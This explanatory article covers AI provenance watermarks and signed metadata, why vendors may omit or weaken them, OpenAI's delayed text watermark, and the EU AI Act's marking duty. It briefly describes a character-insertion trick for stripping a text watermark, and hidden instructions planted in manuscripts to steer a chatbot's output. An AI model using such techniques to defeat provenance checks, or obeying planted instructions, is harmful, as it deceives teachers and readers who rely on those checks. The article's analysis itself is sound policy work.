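# AI provenance marks controlled by vendors who gain from removing them

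## What provenance marks are and what the party in control can do

A provenance mark is a signal in or on a piece of content that indicates where the content came from. Companies that sell generative AI put these marks on text, images, sound and video so that other people can recognise the output as machine-made. Teachers want them on essays, newsrooms want them on photographs, and AI developers want them so they can keep machine-written text out of their training data. European Union law has required them since August 2026. The company that offers the AI system (the vendor) usually decides whether to apply the mark, and it can lose business by doing so because many of its customers would rather have unmarked output.

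### Three kinds of mark

A watermark is a machine-detectable pattern in the content itself that people cannot perceive. The vendor adds it, usually while the model is generating the content. A detector is a program that tests for the pattern, and it normally needs the watermark key, the secret that determines the pattern. Copying and pasting doesn't damage a text watermark, because the pattern is in the words, but rewriting does. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a public explanation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that a complete rewrite removes the mark, though light editing probably leaves some of it.

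Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the picture or sound it describes. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The program that makes the file records statements about it, such as which tool produced it, when, and whether AI took part. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the statements and hash together with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature against the matching public key. A match shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file or the record since. According to C2PA's own explainer, a match does not show that the statements are true.

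Provenance records are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists deliberate stripping, uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes. C2PA's remedy is to pair the record with a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a copy stored online. Adding a record is also optional, and C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without one. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that treating a missing record as grounds for suspicion only works if authentic content carries records as well. They also call watermarks and signatures functional opposites, because a signature should break when someone alters the file, while a watermark should survive the alteration.

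A visible mark is a logo or notice that a person can see or hear without a detector. Anyone with an image editor can crop it out or paint over it. Sometimes the vendor adds the mark, as OpenAI has done with video from its Sora generator, and sometimes the user decides whether to include one. OpenAI's help pages tell people who want a visible mark on an image to ask for it in the prompt.

### How word choice can carry a watermark

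A text watermark hides a pattern in the word choices a model has to make anyway, since text has no spare pixels to hide one in. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and an ordinary model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking model instead calculates that number from the secret key and the last few words, using a formula whose result looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The model might pick "grey" here and "overcast" a page later, after different words. Readers see ordinary variation, but anyone with the key can rerun the formula and compare its results with the words in the text.

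Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, turned the comparison into a counting test. A language model writes in tokens, which are on average about three-quarters of an English word. In the paper's simplest scheme, the key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. Someone writing without the key will choose a favoured token about half the time.

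Now take a marked passage of 100 tokens. Suppose that at 40 positions the model had two equally good candidates, one favoured and one not, and took the favoured one each time. At the other 60 only one word would do, and about 30 of those fall in the favoured half by luck. That makes 70 agreements where chance gives 50. For *g* agreements in *T* tokens the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{2(g - T/2)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

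which here comes to 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. The false positive rate at that threshold, meaning the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked, is about 3 in 100,000. One of their real samples did much better. It had 36 tokens and a favoured list holding only a quarter of the vocabulary, so chance would give 9 agreements. The detector counted 28, which an unmarked text would reach about 6 times in 100 trillion.

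Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. Sixty agreements in 100 give a z-score of only 2, which about one unmarked text in 44 would reach by chance, while 600 in 1,000 give 6.3. Detection depends just as much on how freely the words can be chosen. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is right, so the key cannot affect the choice. Much computer code is similarly constrained.

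Kirchenbauer's practical version raises the model's scores for favoured words, which shifts its output slightly. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a 2025 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an alternative he proposed while on leave at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness. Google's SynthID-Text and Anthropic's watermark are of this second kind.

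### Who gains when the mark is absent

A motivated insider is a party that legitimately controls marking, signing, detection or publication and gains when the mark is absent. It doesn't need to break the scheme to keep the mark off. The vendor is the obvious candidate. Aaronson reports that OpenAI never deployed his watermarking scheme, partly because it feared that customers would hate it and leave for a competitor. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) describes the same problem across the industry. The first vendor to mark its output risks losing users to rivals that don't, while announcing a watermark earns goodwill even if nobody can check how well it works.

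Events have given the fear some support. After Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions in protest. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) also describes a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that was advertised as removing the watermark. It received more than ten thousand stars within a week, with no published evidence that it worked. Stars are a better measure of annoyance than of lost revenue, but a vendor deciding whether to mark its text would certainly notice them.

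Vendors also have some reasons to want marks. A mark helps them keep their own output out of the next model's training data. Susser and colleagues suggest that marks personalised to each account could also have commercial value as a means of surveillance. They think this is much more realistic for images and video than for text, which has too little room for a strong personal mark.

Platforms, the services on which people publish, control what happens to a file between upload and display. A platform benefits from a missing mark mainly because it gets fewer complaints from the people who upload. Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that their authentic photographs, retouched with AI tools, were getting the same label as wholly synthetic ones. But a music-streaming service that is losing listeners because of bad AI songs has reason to keep the marks intact.

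A user can be an insider, because vendors sometimes let users decide whether their text is marked. The more familiar case is the outside attacker, such as a student who paraphrases an essay to evade a detector. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that customers of OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, can choose to have their text marked. A customer who wants to pass the text off as human work can leave it unmarked. Users' interests also differ. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks, because marks show how much use the company gets for its money, and expect employees to resist them.

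### Six things an insider can do

An insider can omit the mark, apply it only to some customers or regions, weaken it, restrict the detector, sign a false statement, or remove the mark when copying or publishing the content.

Omission, or not applying a mark at all, takes the least effort. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an operator can run an image generator without its marking component, so the share of images that carry a mark depends on how the generator is deployed, not on the quality of the watermark. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, every person who runs a copy can do this.

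A vendor can openly mark only some of its text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, presents the company's text watermark as a response to European law, and the company applies it to ChatGPT text in the EU. Someone who finds no mark in a text therefore cannot tell whether a person wrote it or ChatGPT wrote it for a customer outside the EU. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says this is because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and it is still evaluating other approaches.

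Weakening is harder to see from outside. In the example above, suppose the vendor lets the key determine only 20 of the 40 free choices. The expected count falls from 70 to 60, z falls from 4 to 2, and the detector no longer reports a mark, although the vendor can truthfully say that it watermarks its text. A real system could have a similar setting, a cutoff that switches the watermark off where the model has too little choice. A cutoff can be justified, because forcing word choices in code can break the code. But Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday found no vendor that discloses whether it uses a cutoff, where it sets it, or what share of its output falls below it. An outsider therefore can't distinguish a prudent cutoff from one that leaves unmarked most of the text that paying customers care about.

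Whoever controls the detector decides who can check for a mark. OpenAI offers a public checking tool for its images and audio, but is opening text detection to researchers first. Anthropic has opened its detection API to selected enterprises and takes requests from others through a form. Aaronson called Google "stingy" with access to its text detector, to the frustration of faculty colleagues who wanted to check student essays.

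Vendors have some reason to restrict access to their keys and detectors. Most current schemes use the same key for marking and detecting, so anyone who holds it can forge the mark on other content. Even a detector that returns only a verdict lets an attacker keep editing content until the verdict changes. But restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to find out that a vendor marks its content inconsistently. The vendor sets the detection threshold too, and people whose own writing the detector flags can dispute the result only through the vendor's tools.

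False statements are mainly a problem for signed metadata. If the holder of a trusted signing key declares that a camera took a picture that a model generated, the signature will still validate, because validation only checks for tampering and whether the signer is trusted. The key holder can also mislead by omission. Jia and colleagues observe that a signed history can be authentic and still omit the event that matters.

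Whoever handles a file last can strip its signed record. A platform that resizes uploads or converts them to another format may discard the record without anyone having decided to, so it is difficult to tell whether a removal was deliberate or the result of a default setting.

### Removal and omission

Researchers who test watermarks mostly test robustness, the effort it takes to remove a mark that is already there. Susser and colleagues define robustness by an adversarial relationship in which a responsible provider marks its output and users or distributors try to remove the mark. Researchers therefore attack marked content and count how often the detector still finds the mark. *KeyBound* (2026), a watermark for synthetic speech, assumes a provider that embeds the mark and an adversary who knows everything except the key. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence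 Units* (2026) sets up its evaluation as a game between a provider that watermarks its text and an attacker who wants to remove the mark.

That second paper allows the attacker only weaker language models than the provider's, because an attacker with an equally good one could write the unmarked text directly. This restriction is sensible for studying outsiders, but it excludes the vendor, who has the model itself and can generate text without the key at any time.

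Kirchenbauer's arithmetic shows that a watermark can survive an attacker's edits but can't be detected if the vendor never applied it. Suppose 1,000 tokens all agree with the key, and an attacker who knows the scheme changes 200 of them in the most damaging way. Each change can spoil its own position and the next one, so 600 agreements remain, z is still about 6.3, and the detector reports the mark with great confidence. If the vendor never used the key, the expected count is 500 and the expected z is zero. A stronger watermark would raise z for the edited text, but the expected z for unmarked text would still be zero.

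*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) is unusual in distinguishing forgery by outsiders from what it calls producer non-compliance, where the producer omits the embedding. Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary detection score is meaningful only if the generator embedded the mark honestly. A dishonest generator could even make up a pattern that an unmarked image happens to match. They therefore require a cryptographic proof of the embedding along with the score. The proof catches a vendor that falsely claims to have marked an image, but if a vendor releases the image without making a claim, there is no proof to check.

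A vendor that omits the mark leaves no damage in the content to examine, and a negative result could also mean that the content is human work, came from another company's model or had its mark removed. OpenAI's image checker therefore draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. An outsider can still test for omission by generating long passages on an ordinary account, so that their origin is certain, and running them through the vendor's detector. If the vendor says it marks everything and the detector repeatedly finds no mark, something is wrong. But this test requires access to the detector, and the result applies only to that account's region and product.

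## OpenAI's text watermark: withheld for years, then released in Europe

OpenAI had a working text watermark by November 2022 but did not offer customers marked text until October 2026, two months after European law began to require it. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal saw in 2024 show some of what the company considered during that time, including a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival didn't.

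### The prototype

Scott Aaronson began working on the watermark in 2022, when he took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said he chose the problem because nearly every harmful use of a text model that he could think of required someone to conceal the model's part in it. He reasoned that a watermark would therefore work against most of them at once. His examples included plagiarised essays, propaganda posted in bulk, and text that imitates a person's style to incriminate them.

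The scheme uses the secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. If the possible tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the highest *r*. Otherwise, a standard rule is to pick the one with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. The values of *r* look random to anyone without the key, and the rule picks each token with probability exactly *p*, as an ordinary model would.

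The detector recomputes *r* for each token in a text and checks whether the values are higher than chance would produce. One way to score a token is $-\ln(1-r)$, which averages 1 in unmarked text. Where the model had two equally likely candidates and took the one with the higher *r*, the average is 1.5. If the model has such a choice at 40% of positions and no choice at the rest, a marked passage of 100 tokens should score about 120, compared with 100 for unmarked text. That is a z-score of only 2. At 400 tokens the totals are 480 and 400, and z is 4. OpenAI's prototype, which the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built, behaved similarly. Aaronson said a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

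OpenAI could have avoided watermarking by storing everything its models wrote and searching the archive on request. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in some criminal cases, but saw two problems with it for general use. Search results could reveal how other people had been using the model. The archive would also contain text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, and a match on such text would not prove that it came from the model.

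He hoped to see the watermark in future GPT releases and then across the industry. He cited robots.txt as a precedent. Website owners use this file to ask search engines not to index their sites, and the major search engines comply voluntarily. But he expected this kind of restraint to work only while a few companies were years ahead of everyone else and all agreed to behave responsibly. Otherwise, he said, some safety measures might be impossible without government regulation. OpenAI did not release the tool until October 2026.

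### Ready, but unreleased

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermarking tool had been ready for about a year. An insider says in the article's opening, reproduced by the news digest OODA Loop, that releasing it is "just a matter of pressing a button". Staff had argued about it for roughly two years, torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

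The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) gives more details from the article. The method was 99.9% effective given enough text, and it didn't reduce the quality of the writing. The figure comes without a definition of "enough text" or a false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how useful the detector would have been. The false positive rate matters because a detector that labeled every text as marked would find all the marked ones. Still, OpenAI clearly had something much better than its earlier detector, which looked for signs of machine writing in unmarked text. The company withdrew that detector in the summer of 2023 because it was unreliable.

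In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. It also ran a survey of ChatGPT users that month, and 69% of them thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less if its text carried a watermark and a competitor's did not. Willison (2024), a software developer's commentary on the article, quotes the results of both surveys.

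The same person could have given both the favourable answer and the unfavourable one. People give up nothing by supporting a detection tool in general, and most gain if other people's essays and reviews are marked. The surveyed users were answering about their own text, with an unmarked alternative available. The reluctant 30% can't all have something to hide, since an honest writer who fears a false accusation also has good reason to avoid marked text.

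According to The Decoder, OpenAI's managers discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, because without one they risked their "credibility as responsible actors". Staff had considered giving the detector to teachers, or to companies that help schools find plagiarism, but OpenAI released it to neither.

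### The reasons OpenAI gave in public

After the article appeared, OpenAI added its own account to an older blog post. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) confirms that the watermark existed and says that it withstood local changes, including paraphrasing, but was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as translation or rewording by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. Each word choice depended partly on the preceding tokens, including these characters, so the detector's numbers no longer match once they are deleted.

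OpenAI concluded that bad actors could trivially get around the watermark. Anyone who knows the trick can, and Willison adds that a determined cheat could use another company's model. But in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson observes that most academic cheats are "pretty low effort", and he argues for the watermark as one more tool, not a complete solution. A watermark that caught only careless people would still have been useful to a teacher in 2023.

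OpenAI's second objection was its fear that a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who write in English as a foreign language. Even when the detector correctly identifies wording produced by ChatGPT, a reader may wrongly infer that the ideas came from ChatGPT too. Better detection makes this problem worse because it finds more of these writers. Rules about what a positive result can justify would help, as would limits on who can run the detector.

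OpenAI also worried about the total number of false positives. At the false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 from Kirchenbauer's paper, a detector that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 300. The company was studying signed metadata as an alternative because a valid signature can't appear by accident. OpenAI described this research as early, and the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph into another document. The company gave priority to images and sound, which it considered riskier than text.

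These objections are serious, and even a company with no competitors might have hesitated over them. But they also support the choice that protected OpenAI's revenue, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the objections mattered and how much the revenue did. Aaronson's explanation, quoted by Axios, is about customers: "Every company is leery of doing this unilaterally".

### Two vendors and a 30% loss

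A simple game shows why a vendor might refuse to mark its text even if it would like everyone's text to be marked. Vendors A and B each start with 100 users. If only one marks its text, 30 of its users move to the other, a figure taken from OpenAI's survey. Assume that marking also brings a vendor benefits worth 10 users, through goodwill and cleaner training data. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

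| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 110, 110 | 80, 130 |
| **A does not mark** | 130, 80 | 100, 100 |

If B marks, A gets 130 by staying unmarked and 110 by marking. If B doesn't mark, A gets 100 by staying unmarked and 80 by marking. The same is true for B, so not marking is the dominant choice for both vendors, meaning that each does better by it whatever the other does. Both end up with 100 when they could have had 110. If *v* is the benefit of marking, this happens whenever *v* is between 0 and 30. Above 30, each vendor would mark without any encouragement. If *v* is negative, not marking is still dominant, and both vendors also prefer neither marking to both marking.

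The survey supports a figure of 30 only loosely. People said they would use ChatGPT *less*, which needn't mean leaving, and if each of them halved their use, the loss would be 15. They were also saying what they would do about a hypothetical product, and people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. Some users reportedly cancelled after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, which suggests that some do act on such threats, but nobody has published a count that could replace the survey figure.

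The outcome also depends on where the lost users go. Suppose marking is worth 20 and 30 users leave a vendor that marks alone, but only 15 of them join the rival and the rest give up on chatbots. If B marks, A gets 120 by marking and 115 by not marking, so it marks. If B doesn't mark, A gets 90 by marking and 100 by not marking, so it doesn't. Each vendor does best by matching the other. A voluntary standard of the kind Aaronson hoped for could last in this market, because a vendor that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. In the market in the table, both vendors would have a reason to break the agreement from the start.

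A legal duty on both vendors adds a penalty for unmarked text. Marking becomes the dominant strategy in the table once the expected penalty exceeds 20, the difference between the 30 users at stake and the benefit of 10. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a duty that nobody can check doesn't change the payoffs. If a regulator notices only one unmarked product in four, the fine has to be worth more than 80 users.

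The duty must also cover the alternatives users can switch to. If 30 of each vendor's users can move to an open-weight model that doesn't mark its text, two fully compliant vendors end up with 80 each. They may still comply to avoid the fine, but they have good reason to lobby against the law. A duty that applies in one region changes the payoffs only for customers in that region, so a vendor that cares about revenue would mark its text only there.

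### Finding uses that vendors would want

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that misaligned incentives are the most basic reason for the slow adoption of watermarks. When they wrote, Google was the only company to have deployed a text watermark, in its Gemini web and mobile apps. The first barrier they list is the loss of customers to rivals that don't watermark their text. They also list disputes over who should run the detector, the ease of removing marks, and the unfairness of labelling a text "AI-generated" when a person has put considerable work into it.

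Keeping the detector away from attackers requires an expensive central service to decide who gets access, and it raises questions about fairness and competition law. Liu and colleagues don't oppose requiring companies to mark AI output, but they expect this to be insufficient because companies in unregulated countries will compete with those that comply and people can run open models at home.

They therefore look for uses that also benefit the party applying the mark. For example, a vendor can mark its text to keep it out of its own training data. It doesn't have to tell customers about the mark or give outsiders the detector. The mark doesn't have to survive heavy editing either, since text that people have edited heavily may be good training material. But this removes the conflict of interest by giving up the public purpose, because people such as teachers can't use a mark that only the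 vendor can read.

A secret mark also gives the vendor new ways to cheat. Liu and colleagues mention Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one. A vendor with a private watermark could recognise its own model's answers and vote for them, pushing the model up the rankings.

Customers can want a mark too. A university that buys summaries of restricted documents could have the vendor mark them with a key that only the university holds, so that it can trace a leak. Apple's iTunes store is the paper's example of customers tolerating such a mark. Apple had removed copy protection from its whole catalogue by 2009 but still put the buyer's details in every file, and the store was cheap and convenient enough that people kept buying. If this applies to chatbots, a vendor with a clearly better model would lose fewer than 30% of its users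 by marking, and could bear that loss to start before its competitors.

In-context watermarking, the paper's main proposal, lets someone other than the vendor decide whether to mark text. For example, a conference organiser hides instructions in a manuscript before sending it to reviewers. If a reviewer dishonestly pastes the manuscript into a chatbot, the resulting review contains a pattern of wording that the organiser can detect. The vendor only has to let its model follow the instructions. But attackers also hide instructions in documents, and vendors train their models to ignore them, so a vendor could disable the scheme while improving its security, without deciding against watermarks. The scheme also can't mark text written from a prompt that the organiser never touched.

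### The October 2026 release

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. In an update that day to its general provenance page, the company said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act", whose Article 50(2) requires marking. Over the following weeks, OpenAI was to start marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for "eligible" EU users on free and paid plans. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it is not making the watermark "a global default at launch".

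In August, the Australian publication Information Age had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both committed to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking, would probably mark text worldwide. Anthropic did so, but OpenAI released its watermark only in Europe, saying it wanted to learn from real use before going further.

API customers in every country can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that OpenAI did not say which models support it or what makes ChatGPT or Codex text eligible. OpenAI was also working with cloud providers that resell its models so that they could offer the same option. An optional mark suits the customers Liu and colleagues had in mind, who want to trace their own text.

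Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

The old objections still applied. Rijo reports that rewording or translation still mostly destroys the mark, and OpenAI said that text needed separate treatment because people can change it so easily. In 2024 the company treated this weakness as a reason to withhold its watermark, but in 2026 it released one with the same weakness. The new factor was the law. Liu and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about what regulation could achieve but right about its limits, since OpenAI turned the mark on by default only where the law applied. The objections may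 still have influenced the release, particularly OpenAI's decision to restrict the detector.

### How often the detector finds the mark

OpenAI published test results for a detector set to a false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that in text about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. It found substantially fewer marked passages in mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words lowered the detection rate to 17%.

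A false positive rate of 1% is high for a detector used to accuse people. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 carry the mark, and the detector finds 95 of those. It will also flag 99 of the 9,900 unmarked essays, so more than half of the essays it flags will be unmarked. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more marked text. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to Kirchenbauer's 3 in 100,000 would reduce detection from 80% to about 20% for the shorter passages, and from 95% to about 50% for the longer ones. This partly supports OpenAI's caution about a public detector.

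Changing one word in four could cause the drop to 17% because each changed word affects the score at more than one position. If each word is one token and the watermark uses the two preceding tokens to choose the next, a position keeps its signal only when three tokens in a row survive. With a quarter of the words changed at random, the chance of that is 0.75³, or about 42%. A detector that found 80% of unedited 200-token passages would then find about 16% of the edited ones. This is close to OpenAI's figure, though textGrain may use a different number of preceding tokens and the match could be a coincidence.

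All of these results come from OpenAI. The company says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including Google's SynthID, but Rijo points out that it gave no figures for the comparison. OpenAI promised to add details to its technical report within weeks and to release the technology as open source. Open code would let outsiders repeat the tests on other models, but they couldn't use it to check whether OpenAI applies the mark in ChatGPT at the same strength.

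A researcher with access to the detector could check that from an EU account. Of 100 psychology passages of 400 tokens each, about 95 should test positive. A result of 60 would be far too low to be chance, and would suggest that OpenAI had weakened the mark or left it off some of the text. But OpenAI hasn't published its eligibility criteria, so it could reply that some of the text was never eligible.

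The rollout was still under way a month later. A guide to text watermarks from TIMEWELL (2026), updated on 6 November, described OpenAI's position as "EU-first, rolling out". Abu-Fadel noted that OpenAI had not said at the October launch whether textGrain would ever become the default worldwide.

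## The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which prompted OpenAI's October release, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires vendors to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and to give people a way to detect the marks. Few companies were doing both when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

### An audit of 50 image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, looked for machine-readable marks in the output of 50 popular image generators. They found marks in the output of 19 (38%). The duty did not apply yet, so this shows what companies did before it took effect.

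Ten of the generators came from companies with their own models, such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. Thirty were top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and most ran on other companies' models. The last ten were models and small apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The researchers requested at least two images from each generator, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read the metadata, checked for Content Credentials and ran the two watermark detectors they could find, one from Google and one from an open-source library. They also searched the companies' documentation and any public code for mentions of marking.

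The paper's abstract describes the marking in the 19 systems as adequate, but this is too favorable to 11 of them. Five marked only some of their images, and six relied on ordinary metadata, which lacks C2PA's signatures and which anyone can delete or rewrite. That leaves eight of the 50 systems with a consistent watermark or a Content Credential.

The real number could be higher, because the audit would miss a watermark if the company neither documented it nor offered a detector for it. It could also be lower, because a company that marks 80% of its images at random has a 64% chance of marking both images in a sample of two, and would then seem to mark every image.

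Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the large companies had their own reasons, such as keeping AI images out of their training data and off their social platforms. The marks were often missing when other businesses used these companies' models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make popular open-weight image models, both use the open-source watermarking library. The researchers found the library's watermark in six services that had never mentioned it, but not in many others that ran the same two companies' models, probably because whoever ran the models had left out the marking step.

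### What vendors have to mark

The duty falls on the provider, which is EU law's term for the company that offers an AI system under its own name. The company can be anywhere if it sells the system in the EU or people there use the output. A business that builds an app on somebody else's model has its own duty to mark what the app produces. But the duty covers systems, not models, so a developer that only publishes model weights doesn't have to build in a mark.

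The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out what the duty covers. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission's AI Office will supervise the largest vendors. The duty extends to human work that AI has substantially changed. Vendors don't have to mark source code or its comments, single words and captions, or messages between machines that no one sees. Spell-checking, light polishing and translation are also exempt because they don't change the substance of the user's text. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change the style and meaning.

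The exemption for translation may be a larger gap than the Commission intended. Someone could have a chatbot write an essay in French and then ask it for an English version. Translation mostly destroys a text watermark, and the vendor apparently has no duty to mark the translation.

The vendor also has to decide which of its output needs a mark. One chatbot might write an essay, correct a letter and repair a program for the same customer, and only the essay needs a mark. A vendor that wanted to mark less could classify more of its output as correction.

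Marks and detectors together must meet four requirements, which the Commission explains as follows:

- **Effective:** people can use the system to recognise content that came from the vendor's AI.
- **Reliable:** it identifies that content accurately under normal conditions, across the different kinds of content the vendor's AI produces.
- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
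- **Interoperable:** it works alongside other vendors' systems, so that people can detect AI content whichever technique the vendor used.

None of these requirements has a numerical threshold, and vendors must meet them only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility doesn't depend on a particular vendor's resources. A vendor has to keep up with the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning techniques that the field already accepts as good practice, but it needn't adopt experimental ones. It may also take costs into account.

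This leaves a lot of room for argument. In OpenAI's tests, the detection rate was 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. A regulator could say that isn't robust, and OpenAI could reply that no established text watermark does better. The regulator would need comparative tests to prove OpenAI wrong.

The Commission says that a vendor must provide a means of detection for every marking technique it uses, and that marking without detection does not comply. A watermark that only the vendor can read, like the one Liu and colleagues suggested for cleaning training data, would therefore not satisfy Article 50(2).

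### Deadlines, enforcers and fines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave vendors four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to make systems that were on the market before 2 August comply. Newer systems had to comply from the start. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, so OpenAI's October release probably met the deadline, but the paragraph that sets the date doesn't specify whether an existing product becomes a new system when the vendor puts a new model in it.

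The AI Office supervises systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Most other vendors answer to national authorities. The national authorities have the harder job, because the apps built on other companies' models did much worse in the audit and their owners are difficult to reach. Outside Hugging Face, only three of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined had a provider in an EU country.

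Anyone can complain to a national authority about a missing mark. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the vendor's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is small compared with the losses that OpenAI's survey suggested. In the two-vendor game, a vendor that marked its text lost 20 users in every 100 after counting the benefits. If every user brings in the same revenue, the maximum fine equals the revenue from three users in every 100, so a vendor that had to mark all its text worldwide would rather pay the fine. A vendor that marks only in Europe risks only its European customers, while the fine still depends on worldwide turnover. The maximum fine then exceeds a year's lost revenue if Europe brings in less than 15% of the vendor's total. This may be part of the appeal of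 marking only in Europe.

Besides a one-time fine, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties on a vendor and order its system off the European market. The vendor would then lose all of its customers there, so for a large vendor the threat of removal is a much stronger reason to comply than the fine.

Enforcement has had little time to start, since the deadline for older systems passed only on 2 December 2026. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, including company names and any penalties. It has five years from an infringement to act.

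### What the Code of Practice prevents

The Act leaves the choice of technique to the vendor. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives more specific instructions. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, a group of independent experts, drew it up, and the EU published it in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that vendors can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow it.

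Signatories must put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. In the 2025 audit, no system combined a Content Credential with a watermark. The watermark is a backup if someone strips the metadata. Requiring both layers also lets outsiders detect some omissions, because an untouched file with a valid record from the vendor but no watermark shows that the vendor's marking failed. This check doesn't work if the vendor leaves off both layers.

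Text from a chat window can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark. It exempts very short text but expects a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens. Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so a vendor can apparently leave them unmarked. The Code merely encourages model developers to build watermarks into their models, although the audit suggests that marks often disappear when another business runs the model.

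When a user uploads a picture with provenance metadata for editing, signatories must make their best efforts to keep the metadata. This bars a vendor from deliberately using its editing tool to remove metadata from another company's images. But the rule covers only metadata, so a tool that redraws the picture and destroys the other company's watermark doesn't break it. Signatories must also forbid their customers to remove metadata, though for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories that run a platform are encouraged, but not required, to preserve metadata there.

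Signatories may not sell, offer or advertise tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". This prevents a vendor from marking its output to comply with the law and then selling a tool to remove the marks. The ban doesn't cover general paraphrasing tools, which damage text watermarks but have other purposes. It also binds only companies that have signed, so the developer of the GitHub tool that promised to remove Claude's watermark can ignore it.

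The Code encourages vendors to offer a button that adds a visible label, which users may apply "at their own discretion". A vendor can therefore leave visible marks off, or charge for their removal, without breaking this part of the Code. Article 50(4) requires the person or organisation using the AI system to label deep fakes, but exempts people acting privately. Someone who sees an unlabelled picture would have to suspect that it was AI-generated and then run a detector.

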